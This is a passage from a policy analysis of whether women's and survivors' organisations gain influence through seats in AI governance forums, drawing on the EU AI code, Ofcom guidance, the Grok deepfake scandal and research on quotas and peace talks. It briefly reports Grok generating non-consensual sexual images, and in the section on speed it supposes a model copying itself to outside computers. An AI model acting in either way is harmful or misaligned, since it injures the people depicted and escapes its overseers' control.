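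Access was still unequal, because the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that make the models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave the industry a privileged position. The AI Act itself encouraged the distinction by allowing the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil-society organisations "may support the process". The companies also had a practical argument for extra meetings, since they would have to sign the code and carry it out.

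The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, alongside risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control. Signatories that made the most advanced models would have had to assess the risk of discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a secondary list of risks that companies might consider, together with threats to other fundamental rights. Rights groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act.

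The final code, which came out in July 2025, has four risks that these companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

No version of the code included sexual deepfakes on its main list. The final code gives non-consensual intimate images as an example of other risks, and also mentions discrimination and privacy. Companies must follow a set process to look for such risks and assess any that they judge to be systemic. This is firmer than the March wording, so the protests may have restored some protection. But each company decides for itself, at least at first, whether image abuse is a systemic risk.

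Any of several factors besides the industry's workshops could explain why the drafters demoted discrimination. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a biased hiring tool can do great damage without being advanced. The drafters could have moved discrimination for that reason alone. Companies were also asking for a shorter and simpler code, and the new US administration was publicly attacking European technology rules. The case does show that a thousand participants, many of them from civil society, could not keep a risk on the list once the drafters had decided to move it.

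xAI, the company that makes Grok, refused to sign the parts of the code on transparency and copyright, but it did sign the part on safety. Less than six months later its system was producing sexual images of women who had not consented.

### Women's organisations write their own code

In 2022, while Britain's Online Safety Act was still a bill before Parliament, the women's organisations Refuge and the End Violence Against Women Coalition, the children's charity NSPCC and others published a complete code of practice on violence against women and girls. Two law professors, Clare McGlynn and Lorna Woods, worked on it with them. The bill did not mention women or girls at that point, and the organisations wanted Parliament to make Ofcom, the communications regulator, issue a binding code of this kind.

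They had no vote on the bill, but they found allies who did, including Nicky Morgan, a Conservative member of the House of Lords and former culture secretary, who proposed an amendment with support from other parties. The government would not accept a code but offered guidance, which the final Act requires Ofcom to produce. Guidance is considerably weaker than a code. A platform that departs from one of Ofcom's codes must meet its legal duties in another way, but a platform can ignore the guidance without breaking the law, unless it also breaches a separate duty.

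The Act also requires Ofcom to consult the Domestic Abuse Commissioner and the Victims' Commissioner before it issues the guidance. Both are public officials who do not answer to a membership of survivors, but Ofcom cannot choose to leave them out.

Ofcom published draft guidance in February 2025. Refuge's *Response to Ofcom’s ‘Guidance’* draws on the charity's technology team and a panel of survivors. Refuge welcomed the draft's listing of online domestic abuse as one of four key harms, but complained that it neglected stalking, one of the two problems women most often reported to the team. It asked Ofcom to add stalking to the list and to work with the government to make the guidance a binding code. It also wanted a permanent advisory group of technology companies and abuse experts, including survivors.

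Some of the requests were practical. Refuge asked platforms to make "people you might know" suggestions optional, because they can show a survivor's profile to the man she has left. It also wanted users to be able to block many accounts at once. One member of the survivor panel told Ofcom that people who report abuse need human contacts and regular updates on their reports.

In the final version, published in November 2025, Ofcom replaced the heading "online domestic abuse" with "stalking and coercive control". This is the closest match between a request and a change of the four cases. The request was specific and came before the change, and no company had an obvious reason to want the new heading. Refuge was probably not alone in asking. Parliament had already made stalking a priority offence under the Act, which gave Ofcom a good legal reason to add it, but somebody still had to point out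 the gap.

The guidance remained voluntary. Ofcom could not have turned it into a code by itself, because Parliament had chosen guidance over a code two years earlier. In an earlier interview with Westminster Insight, Refuge's staff had asked the next government to upgrade the guidance if few companies adopted it or compliance was poor. By 2025, Refuge wanted the upgrade without waiting to see how companies responded.

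Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on what the companies have done, so there is no official measure of compliance yet. The first prominent test came weeks after publication.

### Grok and the laws that followed

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs that women had posted of themselves. Grok removed clothes, put women in sexual positions and added bruises. Users did the same with pictures of children. On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, Elon Musk restricted image editing to paying subscribers.

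Emma Pickering, who leads Refuge's work on technology-facilitated abuse, answered that X had put the abuse "behind a paywall" and could now profit from it. According to *Grok AI is monetising abuse and government must act, Refuge warns*, in Today's Family Lawyer, she conceded that the change might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace, but said this would be little comfort while so few abusers were convicted. Ofcom's guidance was not binding, she said, and she asked for stronger regulation with real consequences. As in 2023, Refuge asked the government to act and did not ask for a place in a forum.

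Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the paywall an insult. She told Ofcom to use all its powers, which include asking a court to block a service in Britain. She also said she was prepared to "go further" if platforms ignored the guidance. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Within a week of the paywall, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

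Nobody obtained this change through a seat in a governance forum. A charity's criticism was one small part of the pressure, which also came from newspapers, regulators, foreign governments and many angry users. Apple also changed the AirTag under public pressure, but over years rather than days.

In Britain, the outrage over the Grok images mostly brought forward measures that people had been working on for years. In June 2025 Parliament extended the 2023 offence of sharing altered intimate images to cover creating them or asking someone else to. This followed a campaign by survivors, women's organisations and Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords who had introduced her own bill on the subject. Ministers had not yet brought the new offence into force when the Grok images appeared, and did so in February 2026. The government had also promised in December 2025 to ban undressing tools,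 and after the scandal it said it would do this through a bill already before Parliament.

The effect on EU law was probably larger. In January the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Parliament and the member states were already amending the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify some of its duties. In May they agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The Commission had not included such a ban in the amendments it proposed the previous November, and it is hard to imagine lawmakers adding one to a package of simplifications without the Grok episode. Campaigners were lucky that the Act was already being amended.

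The scandal led legislators in London and Brussels to change their plans, but it had no visible effect on the New Delhi summit's declaration a month later.

### Minnesota's ban and the court order

In the United States, Minnesota went further than the Take It Down Act by making companies responsible for tools that create such images. Molly Kelley, a Minnesota woman whose acquaintance had made sexual images from her family photographs, testified for an earlier version of the bill in 2025, before the Grok scandal. The legislature passed the ban in 2026 by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). It took effect on 1 August.

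Minnesota's law forbids companies to let users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and that victims can sue. xAI went to court a few days before the law was due to take effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

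In September, federal district judge Donovan Frank refused to stop Minnesota from enforcing the ban. He accepted that the state had an interest in preventing these images, and held it against xAI that it had waited nearly three months to sue. A few days later he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted that suspension in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

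MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the block as temporary, and the appeal continues. The court did not strike the law down or rule that it violated free speech. The law had some effect before the order, because xAI had told the district court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. Survivors and legislators had got almost everything they wanted from the political process, but the outcome now depends on judges.

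### Influence with and without a seat

None of the four cases isolates the effect of who took part, because nobody negotiated the same text twice with different participants. The cases also differ in ways that mattered more than who had seats. Britain has a regulator with power over platforms, the Council of Europe needed governments with opposing views to agree, and the Grok images appeared on millions of screens.

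These cases show that groups can have influence without a seat, and that a seat does not reliably bring influence. Women's organisations changed the Online Safety Act through allies in Parliament, and companies were content with the convention even though they were never in its drafting group. But the thousand participants in the EU code could not protect the discrimination clause, and the European Commission, which had about as good a seat as anyone could have, failed to get companies covered by the convention.

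Having powerful allies explains these results better than having a seat does. The campaigners lost in Strasbourg when a government whose signature the others wanted refused to change its position, and they won in London when a minister could grant them something without giving up much. A seat might help a group find such allies, but a good relationship with one member of the House of Lords can also help.

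The case for access is stronger for changes of detail. Ofcom's change on stalking came after a consultation, and groups that tracked the convention's text clause by clause won the small gains in it. The groups would probably not have obtained these modest changes through a press campaign, because few newspapers would report a change to the heading of a regulator's list.

Public outrage also helps some victims more than others. The Grok images were shocking and easy to understand, and the people responsible were famous. A police algorithm that underestimates the danger a woman is in produces no such images, and she may never learn of the mistake. Groups working on harms like that cannot count on a scandal to get the subject on the agenda, so a formal right to raise it matters more to them than it did to anyone during the Grok scandal in January 2026.

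## What studies of other fields show

Researchers in other fields have come closer to isolating the effect of a seat because they could compare dozens or hundreds of councils, medical trials, peace agreements and treaty bodies. None of this research is about AI. Comparisons are most reliable when chance decides who gets a seat, since the places that get one should then resemble the others in most other respects.

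### India's reserved council heads

Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved the top post in a third of its village councils for women. Officials chose these councils more or less at random, so Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, treated the policy as an experiment. They recorded what 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan had built and which problems men and women had brought to those councils.

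In both states, women raised drinking water more often than men did, and councils with a reserved post invested more in it. In Rajasthan, the difference averaged 2.62 drinking-water facilities per village, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. Roads there, which were mainly a male concern, were 8 per cent worse under women leaders. In West Bengal, women asked for better roads more often than men did, and women leaders improved them. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because if women leaders had simply been more energetic or less competent than men, roads should have changed in the same direction in both states.

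The researchers also considered whether the women governed differently because they were inexperienced, came from poorer backgrounds or expected not to be re-elected. They found no evidence for any of these explanations. In West Bengal, but not in Rajasthan, village women also participated more in council business when a woman led the council.

The head of a village council has far more power than a charity at a summit. She is elected, and she helps decide how to spend public money on wells and roads. India had also reserved a third of ordinary seats in every council for women, so nearly all the councils Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared had women members. Spending still changed when a woman took charge, so ordinary membership had evidently not been enough to bring spending into line with what women asked for.

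Later research on these quotas is mixed. Lakshmi Iyer and colleagues found in 2012 that recorded crimes against women rose by 46 per cent after Indian states introduced the reservations. They concluded that women were reporting more crimes and the police were recording more of them, and that violence had probably not increased. States adopted the reform at different times for their own reasons, so this evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide. It is still relevant to abuse charities because it suggests that official counts of abuse can rise when victims gain influence.

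Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao's 2008 study of four southern Indian states found that women in reserved posts performed much like men. The women did better where the upper castes were less dominant and where the quotas had existed longer. Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani's 2013 study of a related quota, for council heads from marginalised castes and tribes, found that it had little effect on who received public benefits. Party loyalties seemed to matter more. So even a seat with a budget may change little if someone else controls its holder.

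Lori Beaman and colleagues reported in 2009 that women in West Bengal became more likely to stand for and win unreserved posts only in councils that had reserved the top post for women at two elections in a row. An organisation invited to one AI summit, however, cannot count on being invited to another.

### Patients in medical research

Some researchers have also assigned patient involvement at random. A 2018 *BMJ* review by Joanna Crocker and colleagues combined 26 studies to find out whether medical trials recruit more people when patients or members of the public help to plan or run them. On average, involvement raised the odds of joining by 16 per cent, with a margin of error from 1 to 34 per cent. If 20 per cent of the people invited to a trial would normally join, involvement would raise that to about 22.5 per cent. The reviewers could not tell whether involvement made participants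 more likely to stay until the end, because too few studies had measured this.

The odds of joining roughly tripled in trials that involved people with the illness in question, but barely changed in trials that involved other members of the public. This supports the idea that lived experience contributes something that general public involvement does not. However, the comparison was exploratory and included few studies, and nobody had assigned trials to one kind of involvement or the other.

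Recruiting patients for a trial is also a narrow goal, and one that researchers and patients usually share. Dianne Lowe and colleagues reviewed the evidence on committees and similar groups in which patients and health professionals plan or evaluate services together, which is closer to having a seat in a governance forum. Their 2021 review for Cochrane, known for its strict reviews of medical evidence, found only five randomised trials, with more than 16,000 patients in total. The evidence was too weak to show whether these partnerships had changed the services or anyone's health.

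A result like that shows that hardly anyone has tested these partnerships properly, even though hospitals and research funders have encouraged them for decades. It does not show that the partnerships failed. AIDS activists did change how researchers ran drug trials, but people remember that case because it succeeded. A review of all the available trials is a better guide to what usually happens.

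### Civil society and lasting peace

Peace talks resemble AI forums more than village councils do. In peace talks, governments and their opponents negotiate a text, and organisations that speak for civilians ask to take part. Supporters of including these organisations expect them to win public support for the agreement, while critics fear that more participants will make an agreement harder to reach.

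*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) was the first statistical study of the question. It covered 83 agreements from 40 civil wars between 1989 and 2004, of which 28 included civil society in some way. Those agreements had a 64 per cent lower risk of peace breaking down between the signatories, according to a summary of the research by the peacebuilding charity Conciliation Resources. Nilsson counted peace as having broken down if fighting between the signatories killed more than 25 people in a year. The result held after Nilsson controlled for wealth and for the length and intensity of the wars.

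Campaigners could easily overstate what the 64 per cent figure shows. An agreement counted as inclusive if civil society had helped to draft it or if the text gave such groups a role in what followed the agreement. Some of the 28 agreements therefore provide no evidence of the effect of a seat in the talks. Twenty-two of them also included political parties, which may have contributed to the result.

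Nobody assigned civil society groups to peace talks at random, either. Groups may get in more often when a conflict is already easier to settle. Researchers call this selection bias, and it can make groups appear to help even when they have no effect. Suppose there are 100 conflicts, 50 easy to settle and 50 hard. Peace lasts in 80 per cent of the easy ones and 20 per cent of the hard ones, whether or not groups take part. But negotiators admit groups to 40 of the easy talks and only 10 of the hard ones.

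| | Peace lasted, groups admitted | Peace lasted, groups kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conflicts | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard conflicts | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All conflicts | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Within each kind of conflict, admitting groups made no difference, but someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it cuts the risk of failure by more than half, from 68 per cent to 32. Researchers can correct for this if they can measure what made some conflicts easier. Nilsson could do that for wealth and the length of a war, but it is much harder to measure whether two commanders privately wanted to stop fighting. If mediators instead bring in civil society mainly when talks are desperate, a simple comparison will make the groups look less useful than they are.

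Krause, Krause and Bränfors (2018), in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace*, found an even larger difference for women. They checked who signed 82 peace agreements from 1989 to 2011. When at least one signatory was a woman from the country concerned, the risk of renewed fighting at any given time was 90 to 95 per cent lower. They estimated that peace had about a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years with a woman's signature and about 25 per cent without one.

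Those figures depend on very few cases. The 13 agreements that women had signed came from only six peace processes: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, El Salvador, Guatemala, Liberia, Northern Ireland and Papua New Guinea. Different outcomes in two of them would have changed the result substantially. The researchers looked for a common reason why women had gained entry to these six talks and found none. This makes selection bias less likely, but they acknowledged that they could not rule it out.

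One possible explanation is that women delegates may have made a difference through their links to women's groups outside the talks. In Guatemala, Luz Méndez, the only woman in the rebel delegation, met regularly with women's organisations that had no access to the talks, and the agreements included commitments on women's access to land and credit. In Liberia, women delegates passed information to activists outside, who once barricaded the negotiators in when the talks stalled. Five of the six processes ended in comprehensive agreements. After ten years, 89 per cent of the provisions in the typical one had been carried out, compared with 77 per cent for 29 agreements that no woman had signed. But Ruby Miringka, the only woman delegate in Papua New Guinea, also had strong links to women's groups and had little influence on what the agreement said.

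The study offers less support for giving organisations seats, because many of the women who signed represented governments or armed groups. When Krause and colleagues tested whether agreements that provided for civil society lasted longer, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and in their fullest analysis such agreements were less durable. That conflicts with Nilsson's result, even though both studies relied on the wording of agreements and covered many of the same wars. It is not yet clear whether mentioning civil society in an agreement helps. The cases do suggest that an organisation without a seat can gain a lot from a delegate who has real authority and keeps in touch with it. For Refuge, that delegate might be an official in the British delegation.

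### Who gets into international organisations

Selection also affects research on international organisations, because governments decide which of these organisations' meetings to open to outside groups. *Democratic Memberships in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito, 2016) cites an estimate that 56 per cent of international organisations gave outside groups some form of access in 1990 and more than 90 per cent did in 2010. These groups include companies and foundations as well as charities.

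In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) studied why international bodies had opened up to outside groups. They collected the formal rules of 298 bodies in 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010. Bodies mostly opened up when they needed something that outside groups could provide, such as expertise or help in carrying out projects, and when more of their members were democracies. They stayed closed when governments feared losing control. By 2010, human-rights bodies were the most open, and finance and security bodies were the least.

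Tallberg and colleagues found only limited support for many scholars' earlier view that organisations opened up because governments came to accept participation as right in principle. They argued that earlier researchers had been misled by studying famous examples such as the UN and the EU. If they are right, a charity that offers a forum useful evidence has a better chance of getting in than one that relies on the all-affected principle. A survey of more than 400 non-governmental organisations by Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, supports this by linking influence to the exchange of information for access. Organisations may misjudge their own influence, but the researchers also interviewed officials.

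### Do green groups make treaties greener?

Environmental talks are the best-studied case of outside groups trying to strengthen international commitments. Böhmelt and Betzold (2013), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, analysed environmental regimes from 1946 to 1998 and found that states made stronger commitments when environmental groups had more access to the negotiations and when more of them took part. They describe this as an association. Governments that already want a strong treaty may be more willing to let these groups in, just as negotiators in the worked example let groups into the easy talks.

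*Civil society lobbying and countries' climate change policies* (Böhmelt, 2013) examined national delegations to the UN climate talks, some of which include people from campaign groups or business. It matched countries that were as similar as possible except that one had given such groups access to its delegation and the other had not. After this matching, green groups no longer appeared to influence national policy. Business groups did, and to Böhmelt's surprise they seemed to have pushed governments towards greener positions.

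Matching can only correct for differences that the researcher has measured, so it is not as good as a lottery. But the contrast between the two studies is a reason not to credit campaigners with a strong text just because they were present. It also suggests that equal access need not mean equal influence. A government that admits both Refuge and a large AI company to its delegation may still depend on the company to carry out whatever the delegation agrees.

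The kind of access groups have may matter more than how many attend. Vikberg, in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, counted the outside groups at meetings of 15 bodies in eight global organisations from 1975 to 2017, and the decisions those bodies adopted. He found no overall link between the two numbers. But ten more groups were associated with about 4 per cent more decisions in bodies where groups could take an active part, for example by making statements, and with about 2 per cent fewer where they could only watch.

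Vikberg compared two bodies of the same organisation in the same year, which rules out many other explanations, such as a sudden crisis affecting the whole organisation. But the finding is fragile. When he left out the World Trade Organization's ministerial conference, which attracts far more groups than the other meetings, one version of the analysis gave the opposite result. He considered that version unreliable because it lost much of the data on bodies where groups only watch. The number of decisions is also a poor measure of their quality, since a body that adopted ten empty resolutions on deepfakes would score higher than one that adopted a single strict rule.

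### Does inclusion make a forum look more legitimate?

A forum might gain public trust by including outside groups even if its decisions stay the same. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes three survey experiments that Gampfer and Thomas Bernauer ran on this question. When participants chose five people to represent their country at the next climate conference, most picked a fairly even mix of officials and people from civil society.

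In the next experiment, some participants saw a delegation of officials only, while others saw one that also had an environmentalist, a scientist and a business representative. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be. In the third experiment, people first rated the talks with one of these two delegations. The researchers then asked them to imagine that the delegation would change the following year, and to rate the talks again. Ratings fell sharply among people told that civil society would lose its places, and rose substantially among those told that it would gain them.

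Participants apparently reacted more to a change in the delegation than to its make-up. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in, since they answered the same questions twice with one detail changed. They were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and do not represent any country's public. With those limits, the results suggest that a host who removes groups from an AI summit would face more public disapproval than one who had never invited them. This gives some protection to organisations that already have access, but only if the public notices their removal, and few voters follow who is invited to AI summits.

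Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, surveyed groups with different levels of involvement in international organisations. Greater involvement did not lead the groups to regard an organisation as more democratically legitimate. *The stakeholder model paradox* (2018) also reports that recent studies had found no such benefit from openness.

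A group that takes part may see first-hand how little its contribution counts, as several did at the UN Dialogue. Groups may also seek access to the organisations they trust least. Either way, a government that gives critics seats to quieten them will probably be disappointed. This is a weak argument against seats, because a charity can influence a text and still think badly of the other people who wrote it.

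### The disability convention

None of the statistical studies tracks whether a group's wording ended up in a treaty. This is easier to trace for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities than for most agreements, because disabled people's organisations helped write the first draft.

The UN General Assembly set up a committee in 2001, after a proposal from Mexico, to consider a convention on the rights of disabled people. In 2003 the committee created a working group of 27 governments, 12 non-governmental organisations and one representative of national human-rights institutions to prepare a text. Most of the 12 were organisations of disabled people, and the non-governmental organisations chose which of them would take part. For two weeks in January 2004 they proposed and debated wording alongside the governments. The group's draft became the basis for the negotiations.

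After that, only states could decide, but the organisations stayed involved through a large alliance, the International Disability Caucus, which commented on the text article by article. Some governments also put disabled people on their delegations. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2006.

Their influence is clearest in Article 12, on legal capacity, the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a contract or refusing an operation. Many countries allowed a guardian to take over these decisions for people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. The World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry, one of the 12, wanted the law to help people decide for themselves. The final article recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to support in using it.

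Some governments resisted to the end. In August 2006 the committee approved a draft with a footnote saying that in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, "legal capacity" meant the capacity to have rights but not to act on them. In those languages, a state could have accepted the article without changing guardianship. The Caucus campaigned against the footnote, with support from other governments, and it was removed before the General Assembly voted. This meets the standard for good evidence of influence because the request was specific, it came before the change, and several states had wanted the opposite.

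Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their organisations, when they make laws and policies that concern them. Article 33 gives these organisations a role in monitoring the convention. Foreign ministries would have had little reason to impose these duties on themselves. But the organisations benefit from the duties, so the two articles are better evidence that the organisations influenced the convention than that they improved it.

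The organisations disagreed about education. Some wanted every disabled child in an ordinary school, but groups representing deaf and blind people feared that a deaf child alone in a hearing class would never learn sign language properly. Article 24 makes inclusive education the general rule, but also requires teaching in suitable languages and in settings that give blind, deaf and deafblind children the best chance to develop. A single delegate for "disabled people" might have secured the general rule without these requirements. Congress faced the same kind of split over FOSTA and chose a side, whereas both sides were present while Article 24 was being drafted.

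Many of the organisations wanted an explicit ban on psychiatric treatment without consent, but Article 17 is a single sentence about respect for a person's physical and mental integrity. The organisations did win the wording they wanted in Article 12, but Australia and Canada, which generally support the convention, weakened its effect in their countries. When they ratified the convention, both declared that they understood the article to allow others to make decisions for a disabled person in some circumstances.

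Supporters of seats often cite the disability convention, which is about as favourable a case as they could find. The whole treaty was about the people asking to take part, who knew things about daily life with a disability that diplomats did not. Disabled people had national and international organisations with members and elected leaders, so it was reasonably clear who could speak for them. No industry stood to lose billions, and few governments wanted to be seen opposing disabled people. A treaty on image generators would face opposition from a powerful industry, and women targeted with deepfakes have nothing like the membership organisations that disabled people had built over decades. There is also no disability convention written without disabled people to compare this one with.

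### How far the findings carry over to AI

How far these findings apply to an AI forum depends on whether the seat carries power, whether the issue particularly concerns the group, and whether the resulting text will bind anyone.

The best evidence is for seats that carry power. Women in India changed spending when they ran the council, and disabled people changed a treaty when they could propose its wording. Most AI forums give outside groups much less power. A keynote at the UN Dialogue is closer to the statements in Vikberg's study, where the benefit is small and uncertain, and there is no good evidence for inviting groups to watch a plenary. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts of the EU's code of practice, but the chairs wrote the text. The disability convention is not a relevant precedent for the Geneva summit while the organisers offer only panels, but it would become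 one if they gave survivors' organisations a place in the group that writes the declaration.

A single forum may discuss some issues that particularly concern a group and others that don't. Women targeted with sexual deepfakes have a distinct interest in how a text defines an intimate image, much as village women did in where the council put a well. Few groups have such an interest in a session on keeping advanced models under human control, and the studies give no reason to expect an abuse charity to improve the result there. They don't show that it would do harm either, because nobody has tested its effect.

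Council budgets and treaties have consequences that a summit declaration lacks. Governments can accept a charity's sentence in a non-binding declaration without having to act on it, so its appearance there proves little. Changes to the Council of Europe's convention or to the AI Act are better evidence of influence because somebody has to comply with them. But governments also most fear losing control over binding texts, and according to Tallberg and colleagues, that fear keeps meetings closed. The Council of Europe's committee shut campaigners out of its drafting group, as their research would predict. Groups will often find it easiest to get seats in forums that produce non-binding texts, where a seat matters least.

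The disability convention was an exception to this pattern, since it was both binding and unusually open to outsiders. It was also a human-rights treaty, and international bodies are most willing to admit outsiders in that field. They are among the least willing in security, the field AI safety has been moving towards. A proposal on sexual deepfakes could go to either kind of body. An organisation of women targeted with them would probably achieve more in a human-rights committee than in a national security meeting, provided the committee had the power to bind the companies that make the tools.

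## The costs of adding seats, and designs that reduce them

An organisation of women targeted with deepfakes might improve a text and still do the forum more harm than good. Governments that want small or closed meetings can point out that large groups struggle to agree, negotiators perform for an audience, some evidence is dangerous to share, AI changes quickly and powerful states can leave. Taking part also burdens the organisation itself.

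### Size

If each participant in a negotiation needs to reach an understanding with every other, n participants need n(n − 1)/2 understandings. Requiring consensus also makes agreement less likely as participants are added. If each independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99 to the power n.

| Participants | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
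|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90% |
| 30 | 435 | 74% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 37% |

Adding subjects to the agenda also makes bargaining harder. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and ten have 1,024, which is more than ministers can examine in two days.

Small groups can also get a lot done without attracting notice. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that wants a slimmer G20, recalls that in 2020 G7 finance officials held dozens of low-profile meetings to coordinate their economic response to Covid, while news coverage focused on leaders' quarrels over attendance. A deal between American and Chinese officials on keeping advanced models under human control would benefit everyone, including the women Refuge helps. If they came close to one, it would be hard to justify risking it to add another subject.

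But the table makes large negotiations look harder than they are. Many pairs of governments have nothing to settle with each other, and some governments negotiate as a bloc. With 100 participants, a chair who circulates one draft and collects comments needs 100 conversations, not 4,950. Participants also don't decide independently, because few governments want to be the only one objecting. Extra subjects can help too, since a government that loses on one may gain on another.

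Both calculations also assume that the forum needs every participant's agreement. If Refuge can comment on a draft but not block it, somebody has to read the comments, but the chance of agreement need not fall. Even a full seat adds few pairs of participants if organisations share it. In a meeting of 30 governments, adding one delegate for all survivors' organisations would raise the number of pairs from 435 to 465, whereas admitting 70 organisations separately would raise it to 4,950.

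Governments themselves have caused much of the growth in the number of groups. By 2025, the G20 had 22 working groups and three task forces, along with 13 engagement groups that let outsiders such as trade unions and scientists submit their views (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Hosts also make room for AI companies, even though they have a commercial interest in the result. Velasco and colleagues argue in detail for a small core group, but they would add the leading developers to it, possibly as observers, for their technical knowledge and to win their support for the outcome. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, although not every author supports every recommendation. Technical knowledge and support for the outcome are good reasons to invite a company, but a host who can seat half a dozen companies can't plausibly refuse one survivors' delegate for lack of space.

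### Bargaining in front of an audience

The political scientist David Stasavage modelled the effect of publicity on negotiations in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, people cannot be sure whether their negotiator shares their interests. If they can watch her, she may refuse a sensible compromise to avoid looking disloyal, so talks that should have succeeded can fail. Closed doors in the model give her less reason to posture, but they also prevent the public from seeing whether she bargained for them or for someone else.

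A British official might want to accept a weaker clause on image tools in return for a firm promise to report dangerous incidents. If the charity Refuge had a seat, the official might refuse the deal for fear of a hostile press release. Refuge's delegate might also be reluctant to compromise, because survivors following the talks could see any concession as a betrayal.

Secret bargaining can cause problems later, when other people have to accept the result. Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret between 2008 and 2010. After street protests in many European cities, the European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never came into force. Many opponents disliked its contents, so open negotiations might not have saved it, but the negotiators would have heard the objections while they could still change the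 text.

A forum can also keep the bargaining private and publish what comes before and after it. Similarly, an invitation-only roundtable in Zürich in April 2026 on plans for the Geneva summit used the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. Its organisers then published the list of participants. A drafting group could do the same and also release each draft, so that delegates could explore a compromise without having their names publicly attached to it.

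### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Some safety evidence would help attackers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely, even if every reader is honest. In November 2026 the British government was investigating a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and suspected that the attackers had used AI tools (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Officials would be reckless to tell a forum's delegates what weakness the attackers exploited while other departments might have the same one. The same applies to tests that show how a model could help someone make a pathogen.

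Governments can give security clearance to named outsiders. The United States has let private advisers, including union representatives, see confidential trade texts since the 1970s. *The Washington Post* found in 2014 that about 85 per cent of these advisers came from companies and trade associations, so clearance does not guarantee balance. Clearance also makes representation harder, because a cleared delegate cannot show the text to the survivors she speaks for, much as campaigners could not consult their members about the Council of Europe's confidential drafts.

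Few abuse charities would need security clearance, because someone can comment on the definition of an intimate image without knowing how to breach a government network. Organisers can close the session on network security and keep the one on intimate images open. They may also have to exclude some companies from the closed session, because a developer has no obvious right to see the weaknesses of a rival's model.

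### Speed

In April 2026, AI models first beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network, and by December they had beaten its toughest one. The EU's code of practice took about ten months to draft, so models could change that much before a similar code was finished. If a company discovered that a model was copying itself to outside computers, a government would need to act within hours and explain its decision afterwards.

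Most forum texts are not emergency orders, though, and consultation is only one cause of delay. The Council of Europe closed its drafting group partly to work faster, but governments still need to ratify its convention.

Late consultation can waste more time than early consultation. Stuart Andrew, a former British charities minister, said in October 2026 that governments too often invite charities when it suits them and "not at early stages" (Civil Society, *Charities left out of early policy discussions too often, says ex-minister*, 2026). His remarks were not about AI, but he held the post when Rishi Sunak's government organised the Bletchley summit. Organisers who choose their advisers a year ahead can send them a paragraph on Monday and have comments by Wednesday. Finding suitable people after a draft is complete takes much longer.

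### States that stay away

The hardest cost to avoid is that governments can refuse to attend a forum or do their work elsewhere. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports that the White House opposes global governance of AI. Governments can also easily find alternatives. The Graduate Institute lists the American-led Pax Silica initiative, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, established in Shanghai about ten days after the UN Dialogue. Survivors' groups could win strong rights in a forum just as the important governments stop using it.

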